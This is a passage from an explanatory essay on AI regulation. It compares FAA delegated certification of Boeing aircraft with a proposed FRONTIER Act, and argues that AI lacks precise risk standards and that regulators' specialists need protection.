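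Companies also find out about most dangers first and can act the same day. OpenAI's September 2026 pause, for example, needed no government order. Rules written too early might make companies spend time on tests that no longer matter. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act partly because licensed assessors can update their methods without waiting for Congress. The FAA's history is also a reason not to rely on government approval, because the agency approved the MAX and passengers trusted it.

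These are good reasons not to make a regulator do all the work, but weaker reasons to have no regulator. Self-regulation works best when a danger would soon hurt the company. It works less well when strangers bear the risk, as in Uber's road tests, or when a pause would let a competitor take the lead. Delegation is safer than pure self-regulation because the government can take the work back, as the FAA did for years with the approval of individual MAX aircraft. An AI regulator would need enough specialists of its own for companies to believe it could do the same.

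### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

Boeing and the FAA's engineers disagreed about the 787's lightning protection, but they used the same limit of three ignitions per billion flight hours. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 4,000 hours a year, that would allow about one ignition every 83 years. Because the standard was precise, Thorson could challenge Boeing's arithmetic, and the FAA eventually asked Boeing to redo the calculation.

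AI has no such standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits but could cause a catastrophe costing $500 billion. An assessor who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent expects a loss of $5 billion and approves the model. Another who puts it at 3 per cent expects a loss of $15 billion and rejects it. Nobody can reliably tell which assessor is right, and a company free to choose between them would prefer the first.

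Delegated certification is hard to copy for AI. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA certifies that a part meets a written rule, and the FAA can check the finding against that rule. An AI company's employee could certify only that the company had run a particular test. Approving a fixed design, as aviation regulators do, also works poorly for AI because developers keep training their models and connecting them to new tools. Even in aviation, precise standards protect people only if somebody applies the right one, which did not happen with MCAS.

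The parts of the 2020 Act that don't depend on a technical standard would be easier to apply to AI companies. A law could require a company to disclose what it knows about a model's dangerous behaviour, let its safety staff talk to the regulator directly, and pay a fine if a manager interfered. Protecting the regulator's own specialists would matter even more than at the FAA, because a specialist who thinks an AI model is too dangerous will often have only their judgement to set against a manager's. A manager who overrules a specialist should at least have to give written reasons that someone outside the agency can read.
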